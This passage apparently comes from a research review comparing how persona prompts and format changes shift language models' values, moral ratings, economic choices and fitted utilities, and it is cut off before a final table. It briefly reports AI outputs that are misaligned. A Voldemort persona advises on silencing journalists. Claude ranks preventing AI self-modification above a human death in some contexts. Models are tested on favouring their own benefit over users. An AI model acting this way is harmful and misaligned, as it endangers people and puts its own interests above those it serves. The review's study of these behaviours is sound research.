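The model introduced itself as Voldemort with each of the first three methods. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples refused, and the version with the full system prompt gave advice in Voldemort's voice.

Besides placing the persona in a different position, the full system prompt includes an instruction to answer everything in character, which the examples lack. Without that instruction, the system prompt's value drift falls to 0.18, much closer to the 0.09 from the examples, so the instruction may explain most of the difference in value drift. It explains less of the difference in adoption, because adoption is still 0.85 when the system prompt contains only the name.

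Rewording the system prompt had little effect as long as it kept the instruction to play the part. Across these versions, adoption ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 and value drift from 0.56 to 0.66. Dropping that instruction changes what the developer is asking for, so it isn't strictly format variation.

The wording of the test questions mattered more. When Berczi and colleagues replaced a leading question with an open one, a measure of how often Voldemort justified implausible claims in character fell from 0.94 to 0.55. They use the open questions for their main scores.

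The effect of a persona also depends on the model. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B had an adoption score of 0.96 as Voldemort, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.35. We could therefore infer little about Claude from a persona share measured on GPT-4.1 or Llama. The scores come from small samples, with 32 prompts per measure for the main GPT-4.1 versions and eight for most others. Value drift counts only movement towards harm, so it would miss a change in harmless preferences. GPT-4.1 scored near zero on it when playing the scientist Marie Curie.

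### Whether single-trait effects last

Even when a persona effect is larger than a format effect in one prompt, it can predict poorly how the persona affects answers to other prompts. Zhou and colleagues tested this with open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, measuring persona effects in log odds.

They used each model's persona effects under one wording to predict its effects under another. On their measure of accuracy, 100% is a perfect prediction and 0% is no better than assuming the persona has no effect. The unadjusted effects from the first wording scored between 69% and 81% in five of the six models. Qwen3 scored only 28%, but multiplying all of its effects by a single number raised this to 81%, so rewording had mostly changed their strength and left their pattern intact. The refitted estimates mentioned earlier, which adjust each attribute separately, scored between 75% and 84%.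 Wording therefore matters, but most of the persona effect remains when the wording changes.

Persona effects were also fairly stable when Zhou and colleagues reversed the two answer options. The effects in the two orders correlated at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model. One reason is that each effect is the difference between two personas, so a preference for the first option cancels out unless it varies with the persona.

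Adding other information about the person made a much bigger difference than rewording. One experiment combined a country, the United States or India, with a preference that was either relevant to the question or unrelated to it. In Qwen2.5, before training to follow instructions, the country's effect was about the same size in both cases. After that training, the effect was 47% as large with a relevant preference as with an unrelated one. The training may have made the model rely less on nationality when the prompt included more useful information. But training had the opposite effect in Qwen3.5 and no clear effect in two other models.

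Zhou and colleagues then placed single traits inside full profiles of invented people, the longest of which ran to several thousand tokens. They either added one line about a trait or replaced one existing detail, and left the rest unchanged. In models without instruction training, the trait kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own. In the instruction-trained models for which the paper reports figures, it kept about 9% to 13%.

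If a trait on its own moves a model from choosing A 50% of the time to 73%, an effect 10% as large in log odds moves it to about 52.5%, and one 2% as large to 50.5%. The rest of the profile may outweigh the trait, or a single line may affect the model less when the prompt is long. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Some effects were so small that the precision of the computer's arithmetic mattered. For the untrained version of Qwen2.5, switching to more precise arithmetic typically changed a trait's measured effect by 0.079 log odds, while the effect was typically 0.064. Zhou and colleagues therefore used the more precise results for Qwen2.5, but they did not repeat the profile experiments at higher precision for the other models.

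## Moral judgments and economic choices across many personas

A persona effect can look large because a study compares it with resampling noise instead of format variation. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 100 short personas from a large synthetic collection, including a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, a hardcore soccer fan and a sceptical statistician. Few of the descriptions mention moral views.

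The models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in character. Its 30 scored items cover five concerns, called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models rated how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong for half the items, and how much they agreed with a statement for the other half. Each model rated every item ten times per persona, for 30,000 ratings in total.

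### Personas against repeated runs

Costa and colleagues calculated each model's robustness and susceptibility. Robustness measures how closely repeated answers agree. To calculate it, they took the standard deviation of the ten ratings for each combination of persona and item, averaged these over all 3,000 combinations, and divided 1 by that average. Susceptibility measures how much ratings differ between personas. For this, they took the standard deviation of the 100 personas' average ratings for each item, then averaged over the 30 items.

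Susceptibility is already in scale points, and dividing 1 by the robustness converts that into scale points too.

| Model | Spread across personas | Variation between repeats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.04 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.92 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 2.3 |

Across all 15 models, the spread between personas ranged from 0.66 to 1.04 points, and the variation between repeats from about 0.01 to 0.31. Squaring each model's two figures gives a rough estimate of the share of variation due to personas, which is 84% for DeepSeek V3 and over 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaving out differences between items. Claude's share is higher because its repeated answers hardly varied; its personas differed only slightly more than DeepSeek's.

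These shares depend heavily on the temperature, which Costa and colleagues set to 0.1. A model gives each possible rating a score z, and the probability of that rating is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose a model is choosing between 3 and 4, and the score for 4 is higher by 0.5. At temperature 1, it picks 4 about 62% of the time, and the standard deviation of its ratings is 0.48 points. At temperature 0.1, with the same scores, it picks 4 more than 99% of the time, and the standard deviation is 0.08, so the noise is about one-sixth as large.

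As the temperature approaches 0, resampling noise disappears and robustness grows without limit, while the spread between personas changes much less. A researcher can therefore make almost any persona effect exceed this noise by lowering the temperature. Format effects don't disappear in the same way, because a different prompt can change which rating has the highest score. Costa and colleagues found that personas matter more than chance at this temperature, but they can't tell whether personas matter more than format because they used one template throughout, with the scale always running from 0 to 5 and the rating always before the reasoning.

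The spread between personas can also widen without the characters becoming more distinct. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the test after fine-tuning four models on insecure code, which tends to make models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The spread rose by 70% on average, but the models also used the ends of the scale much more. GPT-4o's share of ratings at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%, so its characters differed more in part because their answers had become cruder.

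### A format baseline for the same questionnaire

In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) provide a small baseline for format effects. They gave open models a Norwegian version of the questionnaire, rated from 1 to 6, then reversed the scale so that 1 meant the strongest agreement or relevance. They also tried a persona describing an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent with moderate moral views.

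The squared Mahalanobis distance measured how far each model's five moral foundation scores were from the average of 1,282 Norwegians. This distance gives less weight to differences in directions where people vary a lot.

| Condition | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No persona, normal scale | 5.42 | 8.98 |
| No persona, reversed scale | 2.80 | 4.42 |
| No persona, average of both scales | 3.65 | 6.26 |
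| Norwegian persona, average of both scales | 2.05 | 2.37 |

Reversing the scale changed the distance from the Norwegian average by 2.6 for Gemma and 4.6 for Qwen, while adding the persona changed it by 1.6 and 3.9. By this measure, format had the larger effect in both models. However, the measure can miss differences between profiles, because two profiles can be equally close to the average but far from each other.

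Personas that state moral priorities had much larger effects. One persona cared most about protecting vulnerable people and treating everyone fairly, and another about loyalty, institutions and tradition. Switching between them changed Gemma's scores on the relevant foundations by an average of 16 points, on a scale from 6 to 36. Reversing the scale moved its care score by only about 3 points. As with the ADHD personas, the prompt describes much the same thing that the questionnaire measures.

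Results for the smaller Qwen3 8B show why testing personas and formats separately can mislead. Andersen and Dichas included two control items, one that an attentive respondent should rate low and one they should rate high. Without a persona, the model had a 99% chance of rating both correctly on the normal scale but only about a 30% chance on the reversed one. The Norwegian persona raised the chance on the reversed scale to about 98%. The persona evidently affected how the model read the scale as well as which moral views it expressed.

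### Stable averages and varied answers

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, conclude that models keep much the same values whatever persona they play. They gave seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a questionnaire on personal values. They created three sets of 200 personas by combining demographic attributes at random. One persona is a 33-year-old Black Muslim man, born in Macao and living in Italy, who has the highest income level but only an early childhood education.

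The models' average answers were nearly the same for all three sets of personas, with correlations of about 0.99. This is only weak evidence that personas have little effect, because averages over 200 random personas would be similar even if individual personas answered very differently. If the personas' ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 1 point, their average has a standard error of only 1/√200, or about 0.07 points.

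Lee and colleagues also report that, on average, about 60% of answers fell on a single option. If the other 40% were split evenly between the two neighbouring options, the standard deviation would be 0.63 points, close to the 0.66 of the least susceptible model that Costa and colleagues tested. The two groups can therefore describe a similar spread differently, Lee and colleagues as inertia and Costa and colleagues as susceptibility.

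The foundations on which personas differ most are also similar. In the table, the first column averages Costa and colleagues' results over their 15 models. The second gives the share of answers that fell on the two most common options in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and the third the standard deviation of the Norwegian respondents' total scores.

| Foundation | Persona spread in points | Answers on top two options | Spread among Norwegians |
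|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.55 | 90.6% | 3.8 |
| Care | 0.63 | 88.5% | 4.2 |
| Authority | 0.86 | 66.0% | 4.5 |
| Loyalty | 0.89 | 68.1% | 4.6 |
| Purity | 0.98 | 61.9% | 5.0 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that training for safety and fairness makes models rigid about care and fairness. That may be part of the reason, but the Norwegians also varied least on fairness and most on purity, so a faithful simulation should show some of the same pattern. Ratings also have less room to vary near the end of a scale, and without a persona, the models tested by Costa and colleagues already averaged 4.1 out of 5 for care and 4.4 for fairness.

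The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Lee and colleagues emphasise stability in the average direction of the answers. Two personas that rate an item 3 and 5 have the same average as two that both rate it 4. A model can favour fairness under nearly every persona and still give different ratings under different personas.

Lee and colleagues found a large effect where the persona was relevant. On a six-point scale, the average score for valuing tradition rose from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox ones. The persona's sex made almost no difference to any of the values. The researchers caution that the religious differences may reflect stereotypes.

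Lee and colleagues' test of item order is less reassuring than they suggest. They shuffled the questionnaire items for 60 personas and compared foundation scores after correcting for the overall level of the ratings. Care fell from +0.60 to +0.14, authority rose from −0.54 to −0.08, and purity replaced care as the highest-scoring foundation. They report a correlation of 0.77 between the two orders, but the five pairs of scores they print correlate at about 0.49. The higher figure may have been calculated across individual items. Shuffling the items also doesn't test the order of the answer options, although they present it as a check on that.

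### Offers in the dictator game

Unlike a questionnaire, an economic game forces a model to trade one outcome for another. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten open models play a version of the dictator game. The model offers another player a fraction of a pot of money and keeps the rest. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything, so a purely selfish player should offer nothing.

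Most models offered close to half, at least in some versions of the game. Cook and colleagues explain this with a standard model of inequality aversion. For offers up to half, its value function is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p),

where 1 − p is the share the model keeps and α measures how much it dislikes having more than the other player. Raising p by a small amount changes v by 2α − 1 times that amount. If α is below 0.5, the best offer is therefore 0, and if α is above 0.5, the best offer is half. A change of α from 0.49 to 0.51 would move the best offer from one extreme to the other, so a big jump in offers doesn't require a big change in the underlying preference.

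Depending on the prompt, the model advised player A, took the role of player A in a game between two named players, or divided the pot directly with the user. The table shows the estimated offers as fractions of the pot.

| Model | Advising player A | Playing as player A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
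| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Offers in the advice version are near zero because that prompt, unlike the other two, reminds the model that player A wants as many points as possible. The difference between the last two columns is a cleaner measure of framing, and it is still more than 0.2 in both Mistral Small models. Asking for a rationale along with the number, which is closer to a pure format change, changed offers by at most 0.064.

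Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as other situations with the same payoffs. In two versions about a landlord who could lower a tenant's rent, OLMo 2's estimated offer fell from about 0.53 to 0.22 in one and 0.06 in the other, while Gemma 3's rose from 0 to about 0.13 in both. A landlord already has a claim to the rent, whereas nobody has a prior claim to the pot in the original game, so a person could also reasonably make different offers. The results are therefore better evidence about context than about format.

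### Why personas explained so little in the game

For the persona test, Cook and colleagues used 60 profiles from a synthetic dataset designed to resemble the US population. They collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. Persona accounted for 1% to 6% of the variation in offers in six models, but about 65% in the seventh, Gemma 3.

Like Antonia Crockett's biography, these profiles may contain too little information for the task. One describes Kayla, a warm and occasionally competitive secretary who is good at office logistics. Cook and colleagues also varied the instructions for adopting the persona but did not report the effects separately, so the remaining variation includes them.

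Gemma 3's 65% also includes some format variation, because the regression contained a variable for the persona's position in the prompt. Moving the persona between the system prompt and the user's message changed Gemma's average offer by 0.185 of the pot. When Cook and colleagues analysed the two positions separately, persona details and pot size still explained 70% of the variation with the persona in the system prompt and 50% with it in the user's message. Without a persona, Gemma offered nothing from any of the three perspectives.

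The paper's conclusion that reframing works better than personas fits most of the models but not Gemma 3. It also rests on two separate sets of experiments. One reports persona effects as shares of variance and the other reports framing effects as changes in offers, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable.

Cook and colleagues found a similar pattern in a job-search task, where an unemployed worker accepts or rejects wage offers. They used the lowest wage each model accepted to estimate a discount factor between 0 and 1, which measures the weight the model's choices give to income in the next period compared with income now. Presenting the task as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised the factor by 0.46 in Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.52 in OLMo 2. Personas explained at most 6% of the variation in any model, and about 1% in Gemma 3. The experiments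 also varied wages and unemployment benefits, which probably lowered the share explained by personas.

### Personas with stated priorities

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used personas that say what matters to them. They wrote 24 profiles with different priorities for money, equality and the environment. Leaving out a constant scale factor, they represent these priorities as

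U = θm[(1 − θa)X + θaY] − θeq|X − Y| + θenvE,

where X is the model's earnings, Y is its partner's earnings and E is the environmental outcome. The money weight θm, the size of the equality weight θeq and the environmental weight θenv add up to 1. The altruism weight θa is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings. A wholly selfish persona has an altruism weight of 0.

Three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, played three games with a scripted partner. In one they contributed to a shared fund, in another they tried to prevent a collective loss, and in the third they drew on a shared resource that could collapse. Each game had 500 scenarios of one to five rounds. The models also made 15 sets of one-off choices based largely on established economic tests, such as dividing money or giving up money to benefit the environment.

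Abels and colleagues inferred the weights from the choices, much as researchers infer utilities from choices between pairs of outcomes. Their statistical model also allows for random errors, limited planning ahead and a habit of repeating the last action, because a low contribution caused by poor planning could otherwise look like selfishness.

| Persona | Weight measured | Intended | One-off choices | Games |
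|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Altruism | none | about 0.5 | near 0 |
| Favours own earnings | Altruism | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Favours partner's earnings | Altruism | 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Values only the environment | Environment | 1 | 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.99 |

Without a persona, the models gave about equal weight to both players' earnings in the one-off choices but almost none to the other player's earnings in the games. Poor planning can't fully explain this difference, because it also appeared in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan. When the prompt specified whose earnings to favour, the altruism weight differed little between the one-off choices and the games.

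The environmental persona was less consistent. Its estimated weight was 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss but 0.42 in the game about a shared resource. The model may have followed the instruction less closely in the second game, but the weight may also be harder to estimate there. Taking less from the resource can raise a player's own earnings, so selfish and environmentally minded players sometimes make the same choice.

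The correlation between intended and estimated weights ranged from 0.83 in the one-off choices to 0.92 in the loss-prevention game, so the intended weights account for 69% to 85% of the variation in the estimates. These shares are high partly because the personas include extreme ones, as in the ADHD experiment. In the games, profiles with intended money weights of one third and one half had nearly the same average estimates, 0.47 and 0.48.

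Abels and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single wording for each persona and each game, so they can't compare these effects with format variation either. But they found that some departures from the instructions were consistent between games. Equality weights estimated in one game generally predicted those in another better than the intended weights did.

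## Elicited utilities under changes of format, context and persona

Abels and colleagues varied the persona and kept the wording fixed. Mazeika and colleagues instead changed the wording of their A-or-B question in many ways, mostly without a persona, and checked whether the fitted utilities stayed the same.

Their main experiment covers 500 outcomes and 23 models. The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about ten times each, so they started with a random selection of pairs, fitted utilities to the answers, and then added pairs whose fitted utilities were close and whose outcomes had rarely come up. As a result, many of the questions involve close choices, which are also the ones a change of format is most likely to change.

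### Format checks on fitted utilities

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini separately for each version of the prompt and calculated the correlations between versions. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, rephrased the question, and replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue. They also put the question after unrelated material from software projects. The correlations were high in all five checks, and they were above 0.99 when the temperature changed.

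Utilities from two formats can correlate highly even when many individual preferences differ, because the 500 outcomes range from an asteroid devastating the Earth to the gift of a kayak. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1 across outcomes, and each format adds its own random shift to every outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The utilities from two formats then correlate at 1/(1 + 0.2²), or about 0.96, and the gap between them for a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.28. If the utilities follow a bell curve, a range of that width near the middle contains about 55 of the 500 outcomes, so an outcome there could easily move 55 places from one format to the other.

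All five checks also kept the forced choice between two options. This matters because Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o stopped ranking lives by country once it could give a neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models use the position of an option to express indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders, but it took the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000 and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

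Both results are equally consistent with a bias towards "A" that decides the answer whenever the preference is weak, so GPT-4o may slightly prefer the money or the car even though its answers look like indifference.

A small experiment with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did vary the answer format. The models chose between 12 tasks, including designing a deep-sea creature and engineering a lethal virus, and answered either in free text or in a structured format that forced them to pick an option. A statistical model similar to the Thurstonian one then rated each task, with doing nothing set to zero. Every task's rating had the same sign in both formats, but some ratings differed in size by more than chance would explain.

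The difference in size is hard to interpret. Doing nothing is rated zero by definition, so a format that makes it more attractive lowers every other rating. A format that makes a model more decisive moves all the ratings further from zero without changing their order. In free text, both models also often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked, which left fewer choices to fit. The experiment pooled its five question templates, so it gives no estimate of how much the wording mattered.

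Mazeika and colleagues tested personas separately, with prompts as short as "You are Joe Biden." The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. Replacing one famous name with another can therefore change the utilities far more than the format changes did, but only if the two people are known for wanting different things.

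### Choices made while writing something

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the purpose of the choice instead of its format. In four conditions, they told each of five models that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens within that task before choosing A or B. A fifth, neutral condition contained only the question.

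A writing context may evoke a character even though the prompt doesn't tell the model to be anyone. A vlog script, for example, makes the model speak in the first person as the user, and a Reddit post suggests a certain kind of author. Writing contexts may therefore fall somewhere between format variation and an assigned persona.

In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two, democracy and life expectancy, were factual. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the winners of the 105 country pairs differed between two contexts, using only choices that stayed the same when the order of the options was swapped. They ran the same test on paraphrases and temperatures with one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

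| What changed | Significant comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

Chance alone would produce about 5%, so temperature had no detectable effect, and three significant results out of 30 for paraphrasing could easily be chance too. The table counts how often a change was detectable, not how large it was, so context doesn't necessarily matter nearly four times as much as paraphrasing. Context was also significant in 37% of comparisons across all five models, ranging from 25% for Llama 3.1 8B to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

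Context had a significant effect in 31% of comparisons even on the two factual traits. Life expectancy in Japan doesn't depend on whether someone is writing a school essay, so part of the context effect must be error rather than a change in values. In this respect, a change of context is like a change of format.

On the subjective traits, every model ranked Global South countries higher in the vlog script and Global North countries higher in the neutral condition, relative to its own average over the five contexts. Studies that ask only the bare question therefore measure one end of the range across contexts.

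### Rankings and exchange rates across contexts

In the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities to 50 outcomes concerning human lives, money, animals, AI, world events and the model itself. They asked about all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order, for a total of 24,500 choices per context. The rankings from different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average, which corresponds to a root-mean-square shift of about four places among the 50 outcomes. The mean shift was 2.5 places.

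The table shows how many rank changes were statistically significant. It also shows how much exchange rates varied across contexts for the median pair of outcomes, measured as the largest rate divided by the smallest.

| Model | Rank changes between two contexts | Outcomes that changed rank at least once | Largest exchange rate ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0% | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 60% | 2.15 |
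| Qwen3 30B | 29.4% | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 17.6% | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.0% | 70% | 3.68 |
| Average | 21.9% | 60.8% | 2.47 |

The 60.8% figure is much higher than 21.9% because each outcome has ten chances to change, one for every pair of contexts. The 2.47 figure also compares extremes. Between two typical contexts, the exchange rate of the median pair differed by a factor of 1.55.

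Some of the changes would matter for safety testing. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog script and for none in the other three contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that human life and self-preservation are among the least stable domains, but the evidence for self-preservation is weaker. About 22% of the rank changes in self-preservation were significant, compared with 20% for money and 34% for animals. Three of the five models ranked the self-preservation outcomes in the same order in every context, so in those models these outcomes moved only relative to outcomes from other domains.

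### Why the exchange rates look so unstable

Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. This ratio is unstable when the second utility is close to zero. If outcome A has a utility of 1.0 and outcome B's utility rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratio falls from 10 to 5. The same increase from 1.0 to 1.1 lowers the ratio only from 1 to 0.91.

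This problem probably explains much of the most extreme variation. For 5% of outcome pairs in Mistral Small 4, the largest ratio was more than 155 times the smallest. The median is less affected, as are comparisons restricted to outcomes far from zero. When Trhlik and colleagues compared human lives with $1 million or $100 million, the largest rate was typically 1.8 to 1.9 times the smallest.

They also ignore the sign of each ratio. If an outcome's utility moves from −0.1 to +0.1, the outcome has gone from slightly bad to slightly good, but the size of its ratio to any other outcome's utility stays the same. The measure can therefore exaggerate small changes near zero and miss a change of sign there.

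The ratio of two utilities also doesn't give the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for the other. Suppose saving one life has a utility of 1, and each doubling of the number of lives adds 0.5. An outcome with a utility of 2 is then worth saving four lives, even though its utility is only twice that of saving one. Mazeika and colleagues account for this by fitting a logarithmic curve to the utilities of different amounts, and they estimate from these curves that GPT-4o would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. But rates calculated this way can also be sensitive to small changes in utility. In the example, a shift of 0.5 in the outcome's utility would double or halve the number of lives it is worth.

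The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a baseline for wording changes. The abstract of *LLMs Contain Multitudes* describes context effects as far larger than those of paraphrasing and temperature, but the main analysis compares them only for country preferences. For the utilities, Trhlik and colleagues allowed for resampling noise when they tested the rank changes, but they did not show how far rankings or exchange rates move when only the wording changes. They found the same broad pattern when they repeated the experiment with one-word answers, so the context effect doesn't depend on written reasoning, but this repeat didn't measure the effect of paraphrasing.

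It is also unclear whether context changes a model's preferences or its idea of what the text should contain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated owing money more favourably in a Reddit post than in other contexts, perhaps because a huge debt makes a better post. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user expected.

### Seven personas and their task preferences

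*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of utilities under assigned personas. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma 3 27B two tasks at a time, in random order, and had it choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, maths problems and harmful requests. They fitted a separate set of utilities for each of seven personas: the Assistant (with no persona prompt), a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an "evil" character called Damien Kross.

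The utilities differed greatly between personas. The highest correlation between any two personas' utilities was 0.51, for the mathematician and the strategist, and the lowest was −0.27, for the slacker and the evil persona. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's, so their task preferences were mostly unrelated and slightly opposed.

Gilg and colleagues also tested a nearly empty persona, "You are a helpful assistant." On a sample of 200 tasks, the resulting utilities correlated at 0.975 with those from no persona prompt. Leaving one source of tasks out of the fit gave correlations of 0.931 to 0.990 with the original utilities. The neutral sentence therefore changed the utilities no more than leaving out a source of tasks did, while the seven personas changed them far more.

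As in the ADHD experiment, the size of the persona effect depends heavily on which personas were chosen. Gilg and colleagues started with 15 personas, grouped them by their utilities, and took one from each group. They treated two personas as redundant if their correlation was above 0.75, so no two in the final set are highly correlated. The evil persona was the only one of the original 15 whose preferences ran against the Assistant's.

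The prompts also describe the preferences the experiment measures. The mathematician has "no patience" for creative writing, and Damien Kross wants to help people write threatening messages. Aura's prompt even specifies which of two tasks she would rather do. Low correlations between these personas show that Gemma can follow such descriptions when it chooses tasks, but not how much its preferences would change under a persona defined only by age or occupation.

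### A probe trained on the Assistant

The main aim of the study was to find out whether different personas use the same internal representation of what they prefer. As a model reads, it computes a long list of numbers at every word or word fragment, called activations. Gilg and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of each task description and trained a linear probe, a formula that predicts the task's utility from them:

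predicted utility = w·x + b.

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of fixed weights, and b is a constant. The probe learned its weights only from the Assistant's choices. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the Assistant's utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in the larger Qwen 3.5 122B.

Gilg and colleagues then gave Gemma the evil persona, recorded its activations for the same kinds of task, and applied the Assistant's probe without retraining it. If the probe had still predicted exactly the Assistant's preferences, its predictions would have correlated with the evil persona's utilities at −0.146, but the actual correlation was +0.243. Transfer also exceeded this baseline in all 42 cases where a probe was trained on one of the seven personas and tested on another.

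However, a probe that ignores the persona could still have a correlation above −0.146 with the evil persona's utilities, because it predicts the Assistant's utilities imperfectly. With an accuracy of 0.867, its unchanged predictions could in principle correlate with the evil persona's utilities at up to about 0.37, if its errors happened to favour tasks the evil persona liked. The measured positive correlation is also small, accounting for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities.

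A second test is more convincing because it compares the same tasks under different personas. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics, wrote a reply carrying out each task, and read the probe's score at the end of the reply. As a control, they trained another probe on a text encoder, a separate model that represents the content of a text as numbers. The control received the same conversations, including the persona prompt. The table shows the average score of the harmful tasks minus that of the harmless ones.

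| Probe | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The probe on Gemma's activations rated harmful tasks lower than other tasks under the Assistant and higher under the evil persona. The text encoder's ratings shifted in the same direction under the evil persona, but it still rated harmful tasks lower, so the content of the conversation doesn't fully explain the reversal. The reversal occurred only in Gemma at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and at both points in Qwen, the difference shrank but harmful tasks were still rated lower. The text encoder's ratings can reverse in response to instructions, as they did for true and false statements when the prompt told the model to lie.

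Much smaller changes to a persona also affected the probe. Gilg and colleagues kept nine sentences of a biography fixed and changed the tenth, for example from fascination with talks on AI to boredom with them. In 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, single traits lost most of their effect inside long profiles. The two results needn't conflict, because the biography Gilg and colleagues used was short and the changed sentence named the subject of the task.

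The representation also influenced choices. In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across the six prompted personas, the chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 5% to about 95%, depending on the sign and strength of the change. This intervention could make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, which suggests that the direction represents more than obedience to the persona prompt.

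### Where the probe fails

The sharing between personas is only partial. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one prompted persona and applied it to another, its predictions correlated more strongly with the utilities of the persona it was trained on (0.67 on average) than with those of the persona being tested (0.43).

Probes almost completely failed to transfer between the Assistant and a persona created by fine-tuning. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 122B to behave as a sadist. A probe trained on the Assistant correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and a probe trained on the sadist correlated at 0.05 with the Assistant's. The sadist's preferences were still readable with a probe trained on the sadist, which reached a correlation of 0.71.

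In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the standard model predicted the utilities of all 11 fine-tuned characters better than the Assistant baseline did, so it is too early to conclude that fine-tuned personas in general keep separate preferences. The malicious character among them had a baseline of −0.14 and a correlation of 0.25, close to the result for the evil persona. The failed test used a different and much larger model, so the failure could be due to the model, the way its developers trained it, or the sadist persona itself.

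The conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the representation as "largely shared across personas". The revised paper claims only that some preference information transfers across prompted personas, which fits these results better.

A probe of this kind may eventually help separate persona effects from format effects. It scores one task at a time, with no second option or option labels, so a preference for the letter A can't affect the score directly. If relabelling the options changed a model's choices but the probe still predicted the old ones, the relabelling would probably have changed how the model answers rather than how it evaluates the tasks. Gilg and colleagues did not run that test.

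### When the prompt says who is asking

All the personas so far were assigned to the model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has also tested how its models' preferences change with the identity of the person asking (a user persona). It reports the results in its system cards, which describe its tests of each new model.

For the 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic first measured preferences over 3,600 tasks and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The standard prompt told the model to complete whichever of two tasks it liked. Other versions asked the question casually without requiring the model to do the task, said that other agents would complete the remaining tasks, or asked which task was most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful. Ratings from the standard prompt correlated at 0.73 to 0.89 with those from every other version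 except "helpful", where the correlation was 0.48.

These correlations are lower than the 0.96 between writing contexts, but this doesn't show that wording matters more than context. Most of the 3,600 tasks were everyday requests, which are closer in value than nuclear war and a gift of money, so their order changes more easily. The versions also differ in meaning, since a task can be helpful without being enjoyable, and only the casual version comes close to a pure format change.

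In a second test, Anthropic had models choose between two situations. In the first, Anthropic made a change that Claude had suggested for its own benefit, such as giving Claude a say in its training. In the second, Claude gave a user some minor help, such as saving them a few hours of work. The table shows how often three models chose the first situation.

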